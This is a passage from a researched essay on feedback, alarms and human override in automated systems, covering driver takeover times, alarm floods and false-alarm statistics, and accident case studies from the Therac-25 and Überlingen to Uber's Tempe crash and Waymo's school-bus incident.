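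One remedy, which Dekker and Woods recommend, is a display that shows how hard the automation is working. Suppose the drone's autopilot is using 40 per cent of its available tilt to hold position, and that figure is rising by 5 percentage points a minute. It will reach its limit in 12 minutes. An operator who can see the trend has most of that time to find a landing site, whereas an alarm set at 95 per cent would give her one minute.

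Norman thought that any competent programmer could build such a display for a known problem, but that nobody knew how to build one for every problem, because the next fault would involve a different system. He also warned that a machine that commented on everything would be as irritating as a back-seat driver. Designers often leave out feedback because the automation works without it. The operator needs it only when something unexpected happens, when it is too late to add.

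His argument rests on a few incidents chosen to illustrate it, so it shows how silence can hide a fault but not how often this happens. He also acknowledged that accident rates had fallen as aircraft became more automated, so better feedback would improve automation that was already useful.

### Late takeover requests in automated cars

A conditionally automated car drives itself in suitable conditions. The driver can read or watch a film but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. Norman pointed out that an airliner's crew may have minutes to respond to an emergency, while a driver might have one second.

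The time budget, which runs from the takeover request to the moment the automation can no longer cope, has to exceed the driver's takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that fits every situation. In one collection of 520 cases, the studies' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Another collection covered 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

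An average is a poor basis for a time budget because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. If ten drivers need 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 12 seconds, the average is 3.5 seconds. A budget of 3.5 seconds would be too short for two of them, and the slowest would need more than three times as long.

Giving drivers more warning before they must take over usually helps, up to a point. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* summarises several experiments on different warning times. In one, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning, but their reactions were safest and least demanding with seven. In another, overall reactions were best with six seconds, and in a third, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

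These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments tested different things. A driver with 20 seconds to take over can look around first, but one with three has to react at once, so a short takeover time can be a sign that the driver had no chance to think.

A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 210 metres in seven seconds and almost 500 in 16. It can easily warn the driver 16 seconds before a motorway exit on its map, but not in advance of a sudden sensor failure.

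Very long warnings have problems too. Liang, Calvert and van Lint describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget rises above the time the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm because they can't see any reason for it. The review proposes a budget that adapts to the driver:

$$T_{\text{budget}} = T_{\text{predicted takeover}} + T_{\text{buffer}}$$

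This would give a driver who is typing on a laptop an earlier request than one who is watching the road. It seems sensible, but it depends on predicting takeover times, which vary enormously, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint call for more research on it. For a planned exit, a simpler remedy is to split the request into stages. *When there is no rush to take over* describes a design that gives information first, then a warning, then a command. An early message is less likely to seem like a false alarm if it doesn't demand immediate action.

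### What the driver is doing and how the car alerts her

The best way to alert a driver depends on what else she is doing. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that drivers took longer to take over when a task occupied their eyes and mind, and longer still when it also occupied their hands, as typing does. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance*, another meta-analysis, also found delays when drivers had to free their hands or the activity blocked their view of the road.

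A driver looking at her phone can miss a message on the dashboard but still feel a vibration. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026) combined 19 experiments and found that drivers generally responded faster to vibration and other touch signals than to visual ones, particularly when their other task was visual. Combining touch with another kind of signal could make responses even faster. Signals to the hands often worked better than signals through the seat, although this depended on the situation.

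These findings support using more than one sense for urgent requests, but they concern only how quickly drivers respond. A driver who feels a vibration still has to look, or get another message, to find out that a lorry has stopped in the left lane.

### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver puts her hands on the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for her first conscious input, which they usually identify by a steering or braking movement above a small threshold, such as pressing the brake pedal 10 per cent of the way. Liang, Calvert and van Lint prefer the second definition because putting hands on the wheel is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations.

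*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* shows that measuring only reaction time can miss the effect of a harder situation. Thirty people took over in a driving simulator under 18 conditions, which varied visibility, the gap to the car in front and how that car changed speed. None of these factors significantly affected reaction time, which averaged 3.12 seconds, but the gap and the other car's behaviour did affect how long drivers took to get the car under control.

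A driver may brake firmly without understanding the situation. She might be braking because the alarm startled her, even with another car close behind. A better test would also record whether she checked her mirrors and chose a suitable manoeuvre, and how close she came to a collision. Liang, Calvert and van Lint also warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where most of this research takes place.

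### Mode confusion and automation surprise

A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. Mode confusion occurs when the operator thinks the system is in one mode but it is in another. It is a common cause of automation surprise, in which the system does something the operator didn't expect.

Suppose the drone is flying at 50 metres toward a 25-metre crane, and the operator types "30". In altitude mode, the drone descends to 30 metres and clears the crane, but in descent mode it descends by 30 metres, to 20, and hits it. If the screen displays only "30", the operator can't tell from it which the drone will do.

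Displays matter so much here because, as Norman explains, people build a mental model of a machine from what they can see of it, their instructions and their surroundings. After giving a command, they can update that model only through feedback. The operator who types "30" while thinking of the wrong mode has no reason to doubt herself until the drone passes 30 metres and keeps descending.

Modes can also change without a command. A car's steering assistance might switch off when the lane markings fade, while its cruise control keeps the speed steady. On a straight road, the car moves as before, so the driver may not realise until the next bend that she has to steer. At Nagoya, the pilots of the Airbus similarly kept pushing the nose down without realising that the autopilot was counteracting their inputs.

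A status display should therefore show what the system is doing and what it will do next. For the drone, a side view with the crane and the planned path would reveal the mistake immediately, even to an operator who had forgotten which mode she was in. The system should also announce any mode change that the operator didn't command. Announcing every change would add more messages, so removing modes that nobody needs is better still.

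Designers can test for mode confusion by pausing a simulation and asking operators what mode the system is in, what it will do next and what would make it change modes. An operator who reads the mode's name correctly may still get the other two answers wrong. The Boeing 757 pilots in Olson and Sarter's study knew which instructions they had given, but often didn't notice when the automation did more than they expected.

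### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion damaged the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A thunderstorm had disrupted the plant that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to keep it running while flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

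*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several failures of feedback. The control system wrongly indicated that a valve was open. The screens didn't give the operators an overview of the process, and there were too many alarms for them to respond effectively.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had taken 15 seconds to read and deal with, they could have handled 88 between them.

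An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than operators can read them. It can happen even if every alarm is correct, because one fault can affect many parts of a plant, and each instrument has its own threshold. A shut valve can cause a high level and a high pressure on one side and a low flow on the other. If each of these upsets the next piece of equipment, there may soon be dozens of alarms with a single cause. The operators have to find that cause while the list is still growing.

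Two widely used guides, EEMUA 191 from Britain and ISA-18.2 from the United States, treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable. ISA-18.2 classes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood. At Milford Haven, the rate was about 125 alarms per operator every ten minutes.

The average can be misleading. If the 275 alarms had been the only ones that day, each of the two operators would have averaged slightly less than one every ten minutes, which meets the target. Companies therefore need to measure the busiest periods separately.

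The most direct remedy is to remove any alarm that doesn't require a response and log the information instead. Software can also rank alarms by urgency, or group those that probably have the same cause. Grouping carries some risk, because the software might attribute an alarm from a second, unrelated fault to the first. A good overview display doesn't have this problem. At Milford Haven, a display comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it could have revealed the blockage even though the valve's indicator was wrong. Any important status display should have an independent measurement to check it against.

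### Why most alarms for rare events are false

An alarm can work as designed and still be wrong almost every time it sounds. Suppose a drone's software checks for a dangerous motor fault that is present in one of every 1,000 checks. The alarm catches 95 per cent of these faults, but also sounds in 5 per cent of checks where there is no fault. The table shows the results for 100,000 checks.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
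|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are genuine, or about 1.9 per cent. In general, the probability that an alarm is genuine, also called its positive predictive value, is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

Here, $h$ is the share of faults that the alarm catches, $f$ is the share of normal checks in which it sounds, and $p$ is the share of checks in which a fault is present. When faults are rare, there are so many normal checks that even a small $f$ produces far more false alarms than genuine ones.

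Catching more faults hardly helps, because even if the alarm caught every fault, only 2 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise the share of genuine alarms to 16 per cent. For half the alarms to be genuine, fewer than one in 1,000 normal checks could set off a false alarm.

Designers can also require two sensors to agree before an alarm sounds. If the sensors' errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in only 0.25 per cent of normal checks, and about 27 per cent of alarms will be genuine. However, the pair will miss almost 10 faults in 100 instead of 5. The benefit will be smaller if the same vibration can falsely trigger both sensors.

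An alarm with a low predictive value can still be useful. With 5,090 alarms for every 95 real faults, the operator has to check about 54 alarms to find one fault. This is worth doing if ignoring a fault would be more than 54 times as bad as making a check. Making checks quicker, for example by showing the motor's temperature and vibration beside the alarm, can therefore be as useful as making the alarm more accurate.

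### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

An alarm gives the operator information when it is silent as well as when it sounds. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which in Meyer's narrower sense means taking no action while it is silent.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. If an alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong but never misses a fault, the operator should double-check its warnings and ignore the instruments the rest of the time. If it misses faults but never gives a false alarm, she should watch the instruments herself and respond immediately whenever it sounds.

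*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested how false alarms and missed failures affect people who rely on an alarm. Using a joystick, 32 students kept a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with an imperfect alarm knew which kind of mistake to expect.

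| Measure | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a failure, all trials | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report a failure after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal trials (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

As the theory predicts, students whose alarm missed events did worse on the joystick task because they had to watch the gauge, but they responded to true alarms as quickly as students with a perfect alarm.

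False alarms affected how students responded to both the alarm and its silence. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect one, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also controlled the target less well than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, even though they knew which mistakes to expect. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they had no need to watch the gauge at those times.

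Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. The evidence is fairly strong on the gauge task, where students with false alarms were both slower and less accurate than students with no alarm. On the joystick task, however, the effects of the two imperfect alarms didn't differ significantly. Each group had only seven or eight students, and the alarms were much less reliable than most designers would accept. The experiment also can't show that false alarms are worse where a single miss could kill someone.

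Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar pattern with alarm systems that both gave false alarms and missed threats. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. Before each image, a red light indicated a threat or a green light indicated none. In two groups, 90 per cent of green lights were correct. Students relied on them when 95 per cent of red lights were also correct, but showed no reliance on them when only 75 per cent of red lights were. In two other groups, changing the accuracy of the green light from 75 to 95 per cent did not significantly affect how students responded to the red one.

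The students saw a light before every image and learned after each answer whether they had been right, so false alarms and misses were equally visible. This asymmetry is therefore hard to explain by people noticing false alarms more easily. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat, so anything that lowers their trust in the system makes them stop relying on it when it indicates no threat. In all four conditions, the students would have done better by following the lights.

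Designers who lower an alarm's threshold to catch more faults should consider that operators may respond more slowly to genuine alarms and may spend time checking instruments when nothing is wrong. A graded alarm could reduce both problems by using a quiet signal for a possible fault and a loud one for a probable fault.

### Warnings that leave nothing to do

A warning can be correct, clear and prompt but still useless. When the drone could land only at its depot, it passed the point of no return with 33 per cent of its battery left. A low-battery warning set to appear at 30 per cent would reach the operator only after the drone could no longer get back.

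The warning fails because it depends on how much charge is left, not on what the operator can still do with it. A better warning would appear when the charge beyond what the return flight needs fell below a safe margin. Like a veto window, this margin has to cover the operator's whole response, and here the drone flies farther away while she responds.

Designers can check each warning by writing down the action it calls for and the last moment that action would work. If no action would work in time, the machine needs an automatic fallback. For example, if a car's sensors fail one second before a bend, most drivers couldn't take over in time. A warning alone would mainly create a record that the driver was responsible, so the car should start braking in its lane while it alerts the driver.

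### When feedback on the operator's own decisions backfires

Operators also receive feedback about themselves. A company might send each drone operator a weekly report on how many of her overrides were unnecessary, hoping that she will make fewer. Such a report could worsen her performance. In a 1996 meta-analysis, the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi found that feedback improved people's performance by about 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of feedback interventions made it worse.

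Some results would look harmful by chance alone. The analysis combined 607 results from 23,663 observations, or about 39 per result. If feedback always had the same average benefit and every study were that size, roughly one result in ten would look harmful. That is far less than the third observed, so some kinds of feedback probably do lower performance.

Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback becomes less effective as it draws people's attention away from the task and toward themselves. For example, telling an operator "You made more needless overrides than your colleagues" might make her worry about her reputation, while "You rejected four clear landing sites because of shadows that looked like cables" gives her something to look for next time.

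The analysis covered many kinds of work but not the supervision of autonomous systems, so it doesn't show how a particular report would affect drone operators. Caution is still warranted, because the easiest way to reduce needless overrides is to stop overriding, which also lets the machine's real errors through. An operator who rejects a landing pad because she sees a crane moving toward it has made a sensible decision, even if the crane stops short of it. A report based only on the outcome would list this as a mistake.

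Repeated disagreement from a machine may also make people doubt their own correct judgements, as it seems to have done in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart sounds. A company that wants its feedback to help should judge an operator's decisions by what she could have known at the time, and report the errors she caught as well as those she introduced. It should also test the report on some operators first and measure both unnecessary overrides and missed ones, because a fall in overrides could mean that operators have learned to recognise good landing sites or that they have stopped objecting to bad ones.

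## Accidents in which feedback or override failed

Experiments usually study one failure of feedback or override at a time, but accidents tend to combine several with mistakes by the organisation that built or ran the system. This was true of the Therac-25 overdoses, the Patriot shootings, the Überlingen collision, Uber's crash in Tempe and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Two American investigations published in 2026 found similar problems in cars now on the road.

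### The Therac-25 and its one-key restart

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays, gave patients massive overdoses at least six times between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated these accidents. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* by Leveson and Turner (1993).

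On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to give a man 180 rads of radiation. She had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, so she moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other settings. The screen listed the settings as verified and the beam as ready. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

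A sheet attached to the machine listed this only as a "dose input 2" error. A technician from the manufacturer, AECL, later testified that the phrase meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, which suggested that the dose was too low. It also classed the stop as a "pause", the less serious of two kinds. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine fired again.

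Later simulations put the overdose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, or roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. The man died of complications five months later.

The first exposure took less than a second, so the operator could not have prevented it. She could have prevented the second by not pressing the key, but almost everything she knew gave her reason to press it. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, reports her testimony that the machine often stopped and that most malfunctions didn't affect patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator had also learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. The design reinforced this impression by letting her press "P" up to five times before she had to reset the machine.

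The patient knew at once that something was wrong, but he couldn't tell the operator because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He was getting up from the table when the second exposure hit him.

The Therac-25 delivered the overdose because the operator corrected her typing mistake faster than the software could handle. One part of the software had already prepared the beam for X-rays, while another positioned the equipment in the beam's path for electrons. Nothing checked that the two matched. The older Therac-20 had the same bug, but its separate hardware circuits kept the beam off, so the bug only blew fuses. Leveson and Turner therefore put less weight on the coding error than on AECL's decision to rely on software for safety.

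AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, and the machine gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they found that fast typing caused the error.

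Feedback had also failed between AECL and its customers. In February 1986, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported an injury, and AECL replied that there had apparently been no others like it, although it had modified the machines after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the year before. A clearer error message would have helped the operator in Tyler, but AECL was unlikely to write one because it thought overdoses were impossible.

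### Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is the US Army's missile-defence system, and Aegis is a similar system on US Navy ships. Both can identify aircraft and missiles on radar. They can fire automatically while an operator watches and can halt the attack, or they can leave the decision to fire to the operator. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army and Navy use them.

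During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so it could not fire until an operator confirmed the target. The operators could override the system by withholding confirmation, but they confirmed targets it had misidentified.

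The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. But if Patriot mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the operator will also think she has less time to question the identification. Army training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given operators confidence in it. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found fault with the system's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy.

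The Navy gives people a larger role. Several trained sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can identify contacts manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual includes a warning that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may not be working properly.

Relying on human judgement did not prevent the USS Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had intelligence warning of an attack that weekend.

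Patriot operators approved the system's wrong identifications, while the Vincennes crew replaced a correct identification with a wrong one. A policy that makes operators more sceptical of the system could prevent errors like Patriot's and still allow errors like the Vincennes crew's.

The comparison suggests that two organisations can give operators very different roles while using nearly the same technology, but it can't show which policy is safer. It covers a few disasters and leaves out how often each system worked. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may not describe that crew's training.

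### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which orders one crew to climb and the other to descend when two aircraft get dangerously close. The planes still collided, killing all 69 people on the airliner and both people on the cargo plane, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

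The air traffic controller had noticed the danger and told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet. They began descending within seven seconds, according to flight recorder data reported by the aviation journalist David Learmount. TCAS then ordered them to climb. One crew member pointed this out, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller repeated his instruction seconds later. The crew kept descending. The 757 was also descending, because its crew had immediately obeyed their own TCAS order.

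The crews had 36 seconds between the first TCAS instructions and the collision, and the Tupolev's crew did not tell the controller that they had received an instruction to climb. That instruction did not indicate that the 757 had a corresponding one to descend, although a crew that understood TCAS could have worked this out.

The collision required a particular combination of decisions:

| | 757 obeys TCAS and descends | 757 stays level |
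|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs** | The aircraft pass safely | The aircraft pass safely |
| **Tupolev obeys the controller and descends** | The aircraft collide | The aircraft pass about 1,100 feet apart |

The 1,100-foot figure comes from the height of the collision, 34,890 feet. If the 757 had stayed at 36,000 feet, it would have passed well above the descending Tupolev. The controller's plan would therefore have prevented the collision if neither aircraft had had TCAS. The collision would also have been avoided if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

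The Tupolev's crew died because they followed the air traffic controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. TCAS was coordinating the two aircraft, and the controller didn't know what instructions it had given, so the controller's decision wasn't the safe fallback that people often take a human decision to be when a machine's advice seems doubtful. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, argued in their *Investigation Report* (2004) that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it. They thought a crew should obey at once and then tell the controller, because discussing the instruction first could use up the time needed to avoid a collision.

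Crews should still disobey a machine in some situations. They have an unusually strong reason to obey TCAS, because another crew is acting on a matching order. Even so, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, makes an exception for dangers such as hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

The main causes outside the cockpit were failings at the Swiss air traffic control service and unclear rules about TCAS. According to *Überlingen*, an article by the aviation company MiGFlug, the pilots' guide to TCAS called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller's instructions took precedence. International rules gave TCAS precedence in November 2003.

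### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The timeline below comes from summaries of the NTSB's findings by Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

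| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, then kept changing how it classified her, which prevented it from predicting her path |
| 1.5 | Planned to swerve around her as if she were a stationary object |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, but did not brake hard |
| 0.2 | Alerted the driver that it was slowing down |

At 40 miles (64 kilometres) an hour, the car covered about 100 metres between detecting Herzberg and hitting her. It alerted the driver only when it was less than 4 metres from Herzberg. The driver grabbed the wheel, but nobody could have stopped a car in that distance.

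Uber's developers had disabled the emergency braking and steering in their own system because it behaved erratically. They had reason to avoid erratic braking, which can itself cause crashes. Volvo's automatic emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's computer was driving. This left emergency braking entirely to the driver, and the car did not alert her when she needed to act.

The driver could have braked or steered at any time. She was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019), and might have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. However, the design relied on her to closely monitor a car that mostly drove itself, which people do badly. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one. Its self-driving unit also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

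Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that the car's sensors detected her early enough and that the delay came from how the software used their data.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software called MCAS to help keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls. MCAS pushed the nose down by adjusting the tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots had raised it.

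The faulty sensor triggered several warnings, but none identified MCAS as the reason the nose kept dropping. The pilots could override MCAS by switching off the motor that adjusted the tail and then turning a wheel by hand, but this wheel becomes very hard to turn at high speed. During a flight that lasted about six minutes, the Ethiopian crew switched off the motor but couldn't turn the wheel far enough, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

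Kahn and colleagues stress that Boeing did not properly tell pilots about the change. Boeing had told airlines how to respond before the second crash, so poor communication can't fully explain why that crew failed. The crew knew enough to try the override, but it did not work well at the speed they were flying.

Kahn and colleagues also describe a third flight, which narrowly avoided a crash. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and that none matched what Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis. An override that depends on pilots responding in a particular way needs testing with ordinary pilots who don't know which fault is coming.

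### Two fatal crashes in hands-free Fords

Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (NTSB, March 2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 in which cars using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles at night. One person died in San Antonio, Texas, and two died in Philadelphia. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact.

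In San Antonio, the Ford was travelling at about 75 miles (120 kilometres) an hour. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to respond to stationary vehicles, because its sensors can mistake signs and bridges for cars and cause unnecessary braking. The owner's manual did not mention this. The separate emergency braking system could in principle respond to a stopped car at that speed, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the system to recognise one in such conditions.

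The driver therefore had to notice the stopped car himself, and BlueCruise used a camera to check that he was watching the road. It alerted him if he looked away for five seconds, but any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In theory, a driver could avoid alerts indefinitely by repeatedly looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing up for 0.2, which would mean looking away 96 per cent of the time.

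The San Antonio driver was looking for directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the navigation screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds. It had given him two alerts in the previous half-minute, the second eight seconds before the crash, but they only prompted him to look at the road and didn't warn him of the car ahead.

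In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using her phone at the top of the steering wheel. When the NTSB tested a phone in this position, the camera classified looking at it as looking at the road. The driver was also impaired by alcohol and driving at 72 miles an hour in a 45-mile-an-hour work zone, so better monitoring might not have prevented the crash.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's BlueCruise system detect repeated short distractions and distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. Both changes would improve the car's information about its driver, which is feedback in the opposite direction from a warning. They would not improve the car's detection of stopped vehicles, although the NTSB also recommended that BlueCruise work only when emergency braking is on.

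### A remote assistant's wrong answer

Driverless cars can have human overseers too, but they may be hundreds of kilometres away. According to an investigation by Senator Markey's office, they give guidance or approval when the car can't reliably determine how to proceed. They generally don't steer or brake.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had flashing red lights and two extended stop signs, but the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, and nobody was hurt.

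The car had correctly stopped, and the human's answer led it to make an error. No emergency required a quick decision. If the car's software still detected the flashing lights or stop signs, a safer design would have kept the car stopped while a second person checked.

The NTSB has not determined the cause, and its account does not describe what the assistant could see. The assistant's mistake is unlikely to explain the wider problem. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. US regulators opened a query into whether a software fix had worked, because most of the incidents they were reviewing happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March 2026.

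### How hindsight distorts these accounts

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Anyone reading about an accident already knows which signal mattered, so an operator can seem careless for missing a sign that would have looked unimportant at the time.

The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with the Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident. "Malfunction 54" probably seemed less ominous to its operator than it does now, because she had seen many unexplained messages and, as far as she knew, restarting the machine had never harmed anyone. Similarly, after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, people asked how its pilots could have failed to recognise a stall despite an audible warning. Kahn and colleagues answer that the warning was one of a flurry of alerts.

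Investigators can reduce this bias by checking how other people handled the same situation. In San Antonio, the NTSB found that the road was lit, that the stopped car was in view for about 12 seconds, and that another driver had swerved around it moments earlier. This is good evidence that an attentive driver could have avoided the car. In Philadelphia, another driver swerved around the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the barriers, so that situation may have been difficult even for someone paying attention.

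The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people could spot hazards in less than half a second of driving footage when half the clips contained one. In another, only 1 per cent of scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes only briefly missed 57 per cent of the hazards. An investigator looking for a hazard is more like the people in the first study, while a driver on a quiet road is more like those in the second.

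Hindsight can also make designers look worse than they were. Uber's decision to disable emergency braking looks more reckless after a death than it may have been, because erratic braking might have caused a different crash. Criticism is stronger where designers had evidence before the accident. AECL had received reports of injuries, and Uber knew that its car would not brake hard in an emergency.

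### Who gets the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that people can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she wrote that the operator may bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities".

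The reaction to the Waymo incident supports her point. The NTSB had published only a preliminary account, but within days a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026). The assistant had answered one question, but Waymo had decided what to ask, what to show the assistant and how the car would use the answer. Blame can also lead to violence. In 2004, a man whose wife and children had died at Überlingen killed the air traffic controller, although the investigators had found failings across the whole control service.

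Kahn and colleagues observe that people often blame the software when an autonomous vehicle crashes, but the operator can also deserve some of the blame. The Philadelphia driver chose to drink, speed and probably use her phone, and Newsday reported that prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. The Tempe case is harder to judge. The driver neglected her only job, but her employer had assigned her a job that people do badly and provided no timely warning.

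A fair judgement of the operator depends on what she knew, how much time she had and whether her override would have worked. The same three questions apply to the company, which usually had months or years to act instead of seconds. The table covers these questions for each case, along with the main causes outside the interface.

| Case | What was wrong with the feedback | Why the override failed | Time available | Causes outside the interface |
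|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | Unexplained code, false low-dose reading, no view of the patient | The operator had no reason to stop, and one key restarted the beam | None for the first exposure; no deadline before the second | Reliance on software for safety; AECL's denials |
| Patriot, 2003 | Wrong identification of aircraft | Operators approved the targets | Very short if the target seemed to be a ballistic missile | Automatic mode as the default; rote training |
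| Aegis, USS Vincennes | Correct, but the crew misread it | The crew's own judgement was wrong | Short, during a battle | Extreme stress and warnings of an attack |
| Überlingen | Controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions | The crew followed the controller instead of TCAS | 36 seconds | Unclear rules; failings in air traffic control |
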